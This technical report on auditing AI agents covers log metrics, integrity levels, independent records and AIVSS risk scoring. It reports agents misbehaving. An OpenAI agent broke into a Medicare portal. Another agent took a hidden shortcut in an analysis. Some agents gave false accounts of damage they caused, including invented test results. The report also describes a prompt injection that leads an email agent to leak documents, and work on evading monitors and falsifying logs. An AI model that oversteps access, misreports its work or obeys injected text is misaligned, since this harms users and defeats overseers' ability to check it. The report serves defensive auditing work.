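The paper's Proposition 1 shows how a single omission can limit this metric. Suppose at least one step in the run could help decide a policy. If a field the policy needs is missing from every such step, the result is ⊥ (no verdict), because a verdict requires every needed field to appear somewhere in the pooled record.

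Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidable. It matters in practice because it means that more logging of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the repository agent's company requires prior approval for every deletion, but its log has no field for approvals. The log can't show whether the agent obeyed the rule, no matter how many deletions it records. The company can't check any other rule about approval either, for the same reason.

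The definition can be slightly too strict. If a rule requires approval and also forbids deletions on Fridays, a timestamp alone can prove that a Friday deletion broke the rule, even if the approval field is missing. The missing field matters only when the other conditions don't settle whether the rule was broken.

Suppose the company has five rules. It can check three from the log: the agent may use only its six listed tools, it must read the bug report before it writes to a branch, and it may make at most 50 calls per task. It can't check the other two, which require approval for deletions and merges, because the log doesn't record approvals. SPDR is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding an approval field could raise it to 1.0, as long as the log also identifies every deletion and merge, including any that a script makes.

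#### What counts as a recorded approval

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, works through an invented case in which an agent emails documents for a firm. The firm requires a person to use a separate authorisation server to approve each external email that has an attachment, and the approval must name the recipient and the exact attachment.

For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The server's log is complete for that period and contains no approval, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the agent's log contains no approval and the server's log for that hour has been lost. The correct result is "undecidable", not a violation, because a person may have approved the email during that hour.

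The repository agent's company could therefore add an approval field and still learn very little. If the agent's own software fills in the field, SPDR rises to 1.0, but the verdicts depend on that software's record of what the engineer said.

### Who was responsible

Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant steps for which the record preserves the whole chain of responsibility:

AC = |{s in P : the recovered chain is as long as ρ(s)}| / |P|

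The chain for one of the repository agent's calls might consist of the tool, the agent and the engineer who assigned the task. The log identifies the tool and the agent but not the engineer, so none of the 20 chains is complete and AC is 0. AC would also be 0 for a log with no names. A separate metric, Attribution Chain Depth, distinguishes these cases by averaging the number of links recorded per chain, which is two for the repository agent.

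The hosting service's history attributes every write to the engineer whose token the agent uses, even if a colleague assigned the task, so an auditor can't reliably tell from the history who assigned it. When several agents shape an outcome together, there may be no single chain to trace, and the auditor has to reconstruct a network of influences.

### Protection against alteration

A record is poor evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues use an ordinal scale to grade how well a record is protected from such changes, so level 2 protection is stronger than level 1 but not necessarily twice as strong.

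| Level | Protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before by a cryptographic fingerprint, so changing an entry breaks the later links |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them |

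The repository agent's log is an ordinary file, so it is at level 0. Signing the file today would protect it from now on, but it wouldn't show that the existing entries are genuine.

Even the higher levels don't guarantee that the log entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's software falsify its log. In 14 runs the software left out something the model had written, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified every time, because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

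A hash chain can also lose its most recent records and still pass verification. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that permits or refuses agents' tool calls and stores each decision in a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed a write before saving it to disk. Five crashes lost seven decisions that the service had already returned, and the shortened chains all passed verification. When the service instead waited until each decision was on disk before returning it, it lost none of the returned decisions in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault.

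Shaw's service recorded some decisions that never reached the agent's software or arrived too late to use, so an action marked "allowed" may not have happened. When measuring coverage, a company that counts permissions as actions could report more activity than took place.

Dai and colleagues also inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They propose adding a separate log written by a process outside the agent's software. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of tests, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The integrity scale doesn't account for who wrote the log, so a score should state this as well as the log's level.

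### Setting thresholds

Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if it meets a separate threshold for each of seven metrics: ACR, RF, LPC, GB, SPDR, AC and the integrity level. They don't add the metrics together, so a strong signature can't make up for missing approvals. They leave out the time it takes to detect a violation, the average depth of attribution and the effort needed to verify the record, because these affect how convenient an audit is, not whether it is possible.

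The repository agent's company might choose these thresholds:

| Metric | Result | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Coverage Rate | 1.0 | At least 0.95 | Yes |
| Record Fidelity | 0.4 | At least 0.8 | No |
| Lifecycle Phase Coverage | 0.8 | At least 0.8 | Yes |
| Gap Burden | 1 step | At most 3 steps | Yes |
| Structural Policy Decidability Rate | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| Attribution Completeness | 0 | At least 0.9 | No |
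| Integrity level | 0 | At least 2 | No |

Each deployment sets its own thresholds because a gap does more harm in some deployments than in others. A team whose agent summarises public documents might accept a fidelity of 0.5, but a bank whose agent makes payments could need every field for every payment. The metrics also depend on local choices. Two companies with an SPDR of 0.8 may have checked entirely different rules, and a company can raise its coverage by leaving awkward actions out of P.

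This flexibility leaves "auditable" without a fixed meaning, and a company can always pass by lowering its thresholds. Nian and colleagues suggest expert judgement, regulation and benchmarks as possible sources for thresholds, but give no empirical guidance on setting them. Regulation doesn't yet supply numbers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. This requirement applies from December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

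Publishing the thresholds together with the definition of a relevant action would at least let outsiders judge whether they are reasonable.

### Security findings as indirect evidence

Nian and colleagues support their case that agents are hard to audit with a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner produced 617 findings, rating 269 as critical and placing 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

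The scanner, from *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), checks for security problems such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions and untrusted text that reaches a dangerous function. It does not measure coverage, fidelity or any of the other metrics. It detects security problems reasonably well, finding 40 of 42 known flaws and raising six false alarms on a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built.

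Nian and colleagues argue that basic security is a prerequisite for auditing, because a tool that accepts unchecked input can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. This is true in some cases, since an attacker who takes over the agent's machine may be able to rewrite its log. But an unsafe tool can still be easy to audit. For example, a database tool that runs any query it receives can have a perfect log of those queries, stored on another machine.

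The number of findings is also a poor measure of how many flaws an attacker could use. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an AI assistant, then marked 615 as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected permissions the developers had granted on purpose. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that a flaw found in code may never be triggered when the agent runs, and reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a platform for building agents. The 617 findings are a good reason to inspect the six projects, but they don't show how much of those agents' activity would be missing from a log.

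### The cost of recording every call

There is better evidence that detailed recording is practical. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that some of them built to intercept tool calls before they run. It checks the text in a call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also records the arguments, output, time and decision in a signed, hash-chained log entry.

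Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would probably not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The timing result answers the objection that checking and recording each call would make agents too slow, but it doesn't include the time a person takes to review a held call, which could be hours. The attack results are weaker evidence, because 48 known examples can't show how well Aegis would stop an attacker who had studied it. The tests also don't show that a company using Aegis would achieve high coverage, since Aegis doesn't record calls that bypass its interception point.

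Shaw's measurements suggest that the time needed to record a decision depends on how safely the service stores its records. In tests on one laptop, writing each decision to the chain took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer's chain could sustain a median of about 58 decisions per second before delays grew too long. The repository agent would not come close to that limit, but a company with thousands of busy agents might.

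### Recovery when logs are missing

Sometimes only an agent's output survives, for example when someone has pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) describes a method for recovering which of several agents wrote each part of a text. While an agent writes, a secret key slightly changes its choice of words. The change is too small for a reader to notice, but an auditor with a list of the keys can detect it statistically.

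With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Identifying which agent had caused a failure was harder. When the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts, the responsible agent was correctly identified in 21.5–24.5% of cases with the method, compared with 0–4.2% without it. Accuracy was only 33–54% even with the names present, so a large part of the difficulty is working out why something failed.

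The method works only if the company sets it up before the text is written. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers didn't test it against someone trying to remove or forge it. The method can also only identify a text's author. If the repository agent deleted a branch and the log disappeared, its surviving messages might mention the deletion, but the hidden signal couldn't confirm that it happened or that anyone had approved it.

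All three sets of results come from tools built by members of the same research group, and all concern open-source systems. The group has not yet calculated the full set of metrics for a single deployed agent and used them to reach an audit verdict.

### The Auditability Card

*Auditable Agents* proposes a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, for organisations that can't calculate every metric. Five of its six questions correspond to the parts of an audit verdict, and the sixth covers what happens without logs. The repository agent's company could fill in the card as follows.

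| Question | Repository agent |
|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments and success or failure, but not results or the programs that shell commands start |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Investigation, editing, retries and proposals, but not approvals |
| Which policies can a program check? | Listed tools, order of work and number of calls, but no rule about approval |
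| What chain of responsibility is available? | Tool and agent, but not the person who assigned the task |
| What protects the record from alteration? | Nothing (level 0) |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The hosting service's history shows changes to the code, but most other actions are lost |

The paper suggests that researchers publish a card with any claim that an agent is safe or ready for use. It also suggests that agent frameworks generate part of the card automatically from their settings, and that marketplaces for agent skills require one before publication.

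A completed card is much more informative than a rating of "has logs", because a buyer can see that the repository agent's company has no record of approvals. But the company writes the answers itself, and a buyer can't tell an out-of-date answer from a correct one. To check the first answer, the company could run a task with a known list of actions, compare the log with that list, and put the log's coverage and fidelity on the card with the test date.

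## Why a complete-looking log can miss what an agent did

Calculating an agent's coverage requires a count of all its relevant actions. If a company takes this count from the log, it will always find 100% coverage, because any action missing from the log is also missing from the count.

### Ten changes outside the log

The repository agent made 20 tool calls during a task, and its log contains all 20. Suppose one of those calls started a script that updates a library, and the script changed ten files: six in the repository and four settings files elsewhere in the container. The log has an entry for the command that started the script but none for the file changes. If the company counts the file changes as relevant actions, the agent took 30 actions. The true coverage is then 20/30, or 0.67, but the company would still report 1.0.

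The log is even less complete for actions that change something. If eight of the 20 calls each wrote one file to a branch and the others read files or ran commands, the log contains only eight of 18 file changes, or 44%. Fidelity doesn't account for the missing actions, because the company averages it over only the logged ones.

Reading every entry wouldn't help much either, because a command's text doesn't show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of an ordinary build command in a project that depends on malicious code. The build reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and alters the user's shell settings, but a person approving the command sees only a routine build.

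The agent's own record is also a poor source for an independent total. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems. In an operating system, the audit trail comes from the kernel, the core program that controls the machine. With an agent, the software being audited writes the transcript to files that the agent's tools can modify.

### Where an independent count can come from

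The operating system, the network and the service that receives a change can all keep records that don't depend on the agent's software. Suppose a later command, recorded in the tool log, sent the script's six repository files to the hosting service. The records would then contain the following.

| Record | Contents | File changes shown, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | Calls and their arguments | 8 |
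| Container's operating system | Programs, file access and connections | 10 |
| Network | Destination, time and amount of data | None, because it shows connections and not files |
| Hosting service's history | Changes the service accepted | 14 |

No single record shows all 18 changes. The container's operating system doesn't record the eight files that the host wrote directly to the hosting service, and the service never received the four settings files. The two records together contain every change, but six files appear in both, so the company has to count those only once to get the correct total.

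Even a combined total may be too low, because an action could be missing from every record. The company should therefore report coverage based on that total as "at most 0.67".

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a routine check of this kind, which pairs each change that happened with one successful log entry for the same type of change to the same target and reports whatever is left over. A leftover change means something bypassed the logged route, or a change logged as failed took partial effect. A leftover entry means the log contains work that never happened. One of each can mean the agent had approval for one target and changed another. In the example, the script's ten files would be leftover changes.

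This check ignores the contents of a change, so it passes an agent that writes the wrong text to the right file. It also misses an agent that reads a secret and sends it away, because the theft doesn't appear on the list of changes. To count reads, the company would need the operating system's record of file access, or the receiving service's access log if there is one.

For code, a list of changes is fairly easy to get. *Before the First Edit* (2026), which studies when guidance reaches coding agents, cites earlier work on shell writes that a log may not track. It also cites a test harness that records each step's changes in a "shadow" Git repository, a history separate from the project's own. A shadow history of the project would have included the script's six repository files but not the four settings files.

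Testers can also check a log by running a known list of actions, but this finds gaps only in the routes they thought to include, while an independent record can reveal a route nobody expected.

### Connecting system records to the agent

An operating system's record includes events from unrelated programs, so someone has to work out which events belong to the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) does this by tracing each new program back to the program that started it. It keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, then uses a language model to compare them with the agent's stated intent.

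This works for the library script, which the agent started. It doesn't work well if the agent schedules a clean-up job to run overnight, because the machine's scheduler starts that job, perhaps hours after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how different kinds of tool handle such delayed actions.

| Tool | What it records | What it would show about the overnight job |
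|---|---|---|
| Application tracing, such as LangSmith | Prompts, responses and declared tool calls | The request that led to the job, but not its run |
| System monitoring, such as Falco | Programs, files and connections | The job's run, but not the request behind it |
| AgentSight | Both, for the agent and its descendants | The request, with no link to the later run |
| AgentLoupe | Both, with labels that stay on files | The request, the run and the link between them |

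AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes that label to the programs the agent starts and the files it writes. A program that later opens one of those files inherits the label. In three tasks with Claude Code, this increased average completion time by 4.5% to 8.0%, so the slowdown is a weak objection to keeping such a record. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also follows files to the programs that later read them, but it aims to connect programs with files, not with the model's intent.

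There is much less evidence that AgentLoupe makes the right links. Bao and colleagues demonstrate it in two case studies and leave comparing it with other tools on such cases to future work. They also haven't measured how often a label connects unrelated events or fails to reach related ones. Until someone does, a count of labelled events will be a questionable denominator.

A company can install these tools only on machines it controls. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the company has to rely on the vendor's log and the services the agent contacts.

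Those services may not be able to distinguish the agent from a person. The repository agent uses an engineer's account, so if the engineer also edited five files that day, the hosting service's history would list 19 changes under one name. This problem seems common. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The survey received 228 responses, and the security vendor Aembit financed it and helped write the questions.

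### What companies say they can see

A larger survey suggests that many companies have general visibility into their AI systems but not a complete record. The security vendor Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. The results include the following figures from Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*:

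- 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems.
- 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.
- 70% said AI now decides and acts in cases where, a year earlier, a person would have had to approve.

The 70% in the last figure may include organisations that let agents act without sign-off on only some tasks. A company that stopped requiring approval for password resets could answer yes and still require it for payments. It's also unclear how many organisations delegate decisions without a complete audit trail, but if everyone answered both questions, the share must be between 21% and 51%.

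The 49% figure is hard to interpret because respondents judged their own visibility. A company that checks its log against no other record could honestly claim to see every action, which would make the figure too high. But "every action" is a demanding standard, and some of the other 51% may have logs that lack only trivial entries. Illumio also has an interest in the result, since it sells software that limits what systems can reach. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar findings from another vendor's report, which asked a different question.

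### Agents that nobody monitors

A company can have an excellent log for each agent it knows about and still miss much of what its agents do. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. In a further survey by the Alliance, 54% of organisations had between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Without an owner, it may be unclear who should read an agent's log.

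Suppose a company has five agents. Four have logs with a coverage of 0.9, and the fifth runs on an employee's laptop with no log. Averaging only the monitored agents gives 0.9, while counting the fifth as zero gives 0.72. If the fifth agent takes half of all actions, the company's true coverage is 0.45. The company can't calculate that figure until it knows how many actions the fifth agent takes, so it should at least report the number of unmonitored agents alongside the average.

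Network records can help find these agents, because an agent that uses an outside model has to contact the model's provider. The records won't show an agent that runs its model locally, or one that an employee runs at home with a company password.

Even developers with large safety teams have gaps in their monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents as of 21 July. It did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making.

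### Records that people read too late

A complete log may not prevent harm if nobody reads it soon enough. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took 15 hours on average in a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the vendor Trellix. If the repository agent finished a 20-call task every ten minutes, it could make 1,800 more calls in that time.

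Whether the delay matters depends on the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that coding agents leave unusually good evidence, because a company can keep their edits, commands and test results. Reviewing this evidence before merging is early enough to stop a bad edit, but too late if a test has already called an outside service or a command has exposed a secret.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined when users noticed that an agent had damaged or exposed their files. In cases where this was known, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The unnoticed cases typically involved silent credential theft reported by security researchers. Since users can't report harm they haven't noticed, the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher.

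#### The Medicare portal breach

Readers can easily mistake late notification for late detection. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, received OpenAI's notice in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

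| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to document the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Better logging might have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on what OpenAI did after it knew. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public, and the Prime Minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. An observability score based on the 83 days would count delays that had other causes as flaws in the records.

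The case also shows the value of keeping records, since OpenAI identified the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs. The review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, but this is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's records of the agent's actions were complete. The portal's own logs could provide an independent check.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, from iTnews, cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion only well after others had contained it.

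### Whether people can act on what they see

Someone who reads a log in time still has to understand it and be able to respond. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh identify four conditions for effective oversight. People need to know what the agent can and can't do, observe its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that developers concentrate on intervention tools, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because those are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But people can't tell when to pause an agent if they don't know what it is doing.

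Magentic-One, a system of five agents, illustrates the problem. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words that takes about half an hour to read. Nobody could check many such answers a day by reading the whole log each time.

This argument against logs is weaker than it may seem, because an investigator rarely has to read everything. An engineer can search the log to find out in seconds whether the repository agent wrote to a fourth repository. Searching works well when the engineer already knows what a problem would look like.

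It would have worked much less well in a case that Passi and Singh observed at a computational biology laboratory. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists initially thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

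The agent hadn't broken any access rules, and a search for errors or forbidden actions would probably have found nothing. It took someone who knew the proper method to recognise the problem. The case also shows that reviewing records afterwards can work when the reviewer has the time and expertise. Passi and Singh describe only a few cases from fieldwork, so they can't say how often such mistakes occur or how many a typical reviewer would catch.

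They recommend showing people the few signs that would reveal a failure while there is still time to act. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked an analysis of walking flies with a simple plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Even a good sign can miss some errors, such as a shift of every label by one video frame, which could leave the plot looking plausible.

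It might help if the repository agent put a short list of changed files at the top of each proposal and marked any outside the expected folders. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests a related approach with YoloFS, a file system that records each command's effects and holds changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, it held every change for review, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. More detailed records can therefore take up less of people's attention if software organises them by effect. However, YoloFS covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a payment.

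Approval prompts can make the problem worse. When an agent asks too often, users may approve every request without reading it or turn the prompts off. A log can therefore show 50 approvals even if nobody considered the requests. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when almost every check finds nothing wrong.

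### Actions without reasons

A log can also show exactly what an agent did without showing why. Microsoft describes an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them to the email agent, which forwards confidential documents to an outsider. Every step succeeds, so measures such as uptime and error rates look normal.

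To explain the forwarded email, an investigator would need to know what text the model had received and where each part came from. Microsoft recommends recording this for every run. The company using the repository agent could then see that a suspicious change followed an instruction in a customer's bug report rather than one from an engineer. The record would show that the agent had received the instruction before acting, but not that the instruction had caused the change. The company could test that by rerunning the task several times without the instruction and checking whether the agent still made the change.

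A company can also ask the agent to explain what it did, but Passi and Singh call models' written reasoning unstable evidence because it is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They describe this reasoning as an explanation that the model produces afterwards, but many models also write out their reasoning before they act. The earlier reasoning can be more useful because the company may spot a bad plan in time to stop it. If the reasoning looks harmless, though, the company can't be sure that it reflects what drove the action.

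Agents sometimes give unreliable accounts of their own mistakes. In the reports of damaged and exposed files where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Because these are public reports of failures, they don't show how often agents' accounts are false in ordinary use. They are still a good reason to store an explanation as "the agent's stated reason" and not as the cause.

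### The privacy cost of fuller records

Fuller records usually contain more personal and confidential information. AgentLoupe reads messages between the agent and the model after decryption. For the repository agent, these could include a customer's name, unreleased code and any password in a file the agent opened. Anyone who stole the log would get all of this in one place. Microsoft advises companies to weigh investigators' needs against privacy, legal requirements and rules on where and how long they may keep data.

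Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects and keeps evidence, not as part of auditability, so their metrics don't penalise a company for keeping too much. The repository agent's company could raise its fidelity by storing every file the agent reads, even if most of that information would never help an investigator.

Counting an agent's actions requires much less data than reconstructing a disclosure, because an investigator of a disclosure has to know what the agent sent. A record of the program, the file's location and the time would be enough to correct the repository agent's coverage from 1.0 to 0.67, without any file contents. One compromise for disclosures is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each message. An investigator who suspects that a particular file leaked can check whether its fingerprint matches, but someone who steals the log can't read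 the file from it. Fingerprints protect short items such as phone numbers poorly, because the thief can calculate one for every possible number.

Wider monitoring also captures more of what people do. AgentSight discards events from programs the agent didn't start, which helps protect the privacy of an employee who uses the same computer. But the same filter can make it miss the overnight job. A record of the whole machine would include the job, along with much of the employee's activity.

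Companies face a similar choice about how long to keep their records. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days to protect its customers might have had nothing left to review.

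## How scope and observability are combined into one risk figure

A security team reviewing dozens of agents usually wants one number or tier to sort them by. To produce it, the team has to decide how much a broad permission counts compared with a missing log. Published methods add, average or multiply the scope and observability ratings, or take the worst one, and the choice can change which agent looks more dangerous.

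### CVSS, the starting point for AIVSS

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes software security guidance, develops the most detailed of these methods, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March. This version scores each vulnerability in an agent separately, so an agent with five known vulnerabilities has five scores.

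Each score starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0 to 10 scale for software flaws. AIVSS requires version 4.0, in which an assessor answers two groups of questions. The first group covers how hard the attack is, for example whether the attacker can attack over the internet, needs an account or needs a user to take part. The second covers damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which the assessor rates separately for the flawed system and for the systems connected to it. AIVSS also uses CVSS's severity bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

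OWASP tells assessors to rate damage to connected systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated authority and its messages to other agents. Permission scope therefore affects an AIVSS score before they rate the agent itself.

### The ten factors

The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, all with equal weight.

| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 |
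|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human sign-off |
| Tools | Has broad, high-authority tools, such as cloud, release or database systems |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its plans and tool use |
| Context | Bases its decisions on broad signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Outcomes vary widely and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
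| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

Tools and Opacity are the closest to permission scope and observability.

| Factor | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read-only tools or no external access | Reading and writing, but heavily restricted or limited to an approved list | Broad, high-authority tools |
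| Opacity | Full traceability and deterministic logging | Partial or fragmented logs, "black box" reasoning | Low visibility, with no way to trace why an action was taken |

Both rubrics have awkward cases. An agent that can read every patient record in a hospital gets 0 for Tools if it has no write access. An agent with a perfect log of its actions is hard to place on Opacity, because the rubric covers reasons as well as actions, and logs rarely establish a model's reasons.

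OWASP gives Opacity the full 1.0 in all ten of its example vulnerabilities, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the agent's records. In one example, a deepfake is used to extort a chief executive, and Opacity is 1.0 because the deception is meant to go unnoticed. That is a feature of the attack, not a measure of how well the operator can see what the agent does. Assessors who followed these examples would give every finding the same Opacity score, so observability would not help them tell findings apart.

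### The formulas and a worked score

The first formula calculates an uplift called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

The term in the first brackets is the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and the factors determine how much of that gap the agent's design fills. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents often consist of ordinary text, so going from a demonstration to a real attack takes little work.

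The second formula adds the uplift to the CVSS score and gives credit for safeguards:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for no or weak mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent through its public interface, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The attacker needs no account and all six damage ratings are high, so the CVSS score is 9.4. The ten factors add up to 9.0. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52. With no mitigation, the total is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

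If the company takes away the agent's powerful tools, the Tools factor falls from 1.0 to 0. The factor sum is then 8.0 and the total is 9.87, which still rounds to 9.9. Making every decision fully traceable as well would lower the score to 9.8. Even with all ten factors at 0, the score would be 9.4, which is still Critical.

The factors matter much more when the flaw is mild. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but a factor sum of 6.5 raises the result to 7.1, or High. Lowering Opacity from 1.0 to 0 would reduce the result by 0.77 points to 6.3, or Medium. The same improvement in traceability would reduce the result by only 0.06 points in the tool-misuse example, although an investigator would probably need good records more in that case, because internal systems had been infected.

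#### Narrower tools and the CVSS score

AIVSS accounts for scope through the CVSS score. If a company disconnects the agent in the tool-misuse example from its internal systems, it should also lower the ratings for damage to connected systems, which reduces the CVSS score. In OWASP's example of an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, the damage stays within one system and the CVSS score is 8.7.

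That agent still gets an AIVSS score of 9.7. With a factor sum of 8.0 and the default multipliers, a finding leaves the Critical band only if its CVSS score is 5.3 or lower. The CVSS score could fall that far if the remaining tools could only read harmless data, because the agent could then do little damage to its own system or any other. Restrictions that still let the agent do serious damage somewhere would make much less difference.

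#### The ten worked scores

OWASP calculates its examples without mitigation. The last column below applies the factor for strong mitigation to the same findings.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS with strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
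| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

CVSS rates three of the ten findings Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so a team using AIVSS this way would give seven findings the same top rank.

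OWASP also argues that the uplift can greatly change the order in which a team should fix its findings. In these examples it reverses only one pair, putting cascading failures 0.1 ahead of identity impersonation, and both are Critical.

### Credit for mitigation

The mitigation factor has far more influence than Tools or Opacity. Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse score from 9.9 to 6.6, from Critical to Medium. Any other Critical finding would also drop to Medium, because the highest possible score with strong mitigation is 10 × 0.67, or 6.7. With partial mitigation the highest possible score is 8.3, which is still below Critical. Mitigation can therefore bring the final score below the CVSS score, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor.

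AIVSS has some protection against false claims about safeguards. By default it assumes no or weak mitigation, and an assessor may choose "strong" only if the safeguards have been validated and work consistently under real operating conditions. An untested sandbox, like the ones in Irregular's exercises, wouldn't qualify as strong mitigation.

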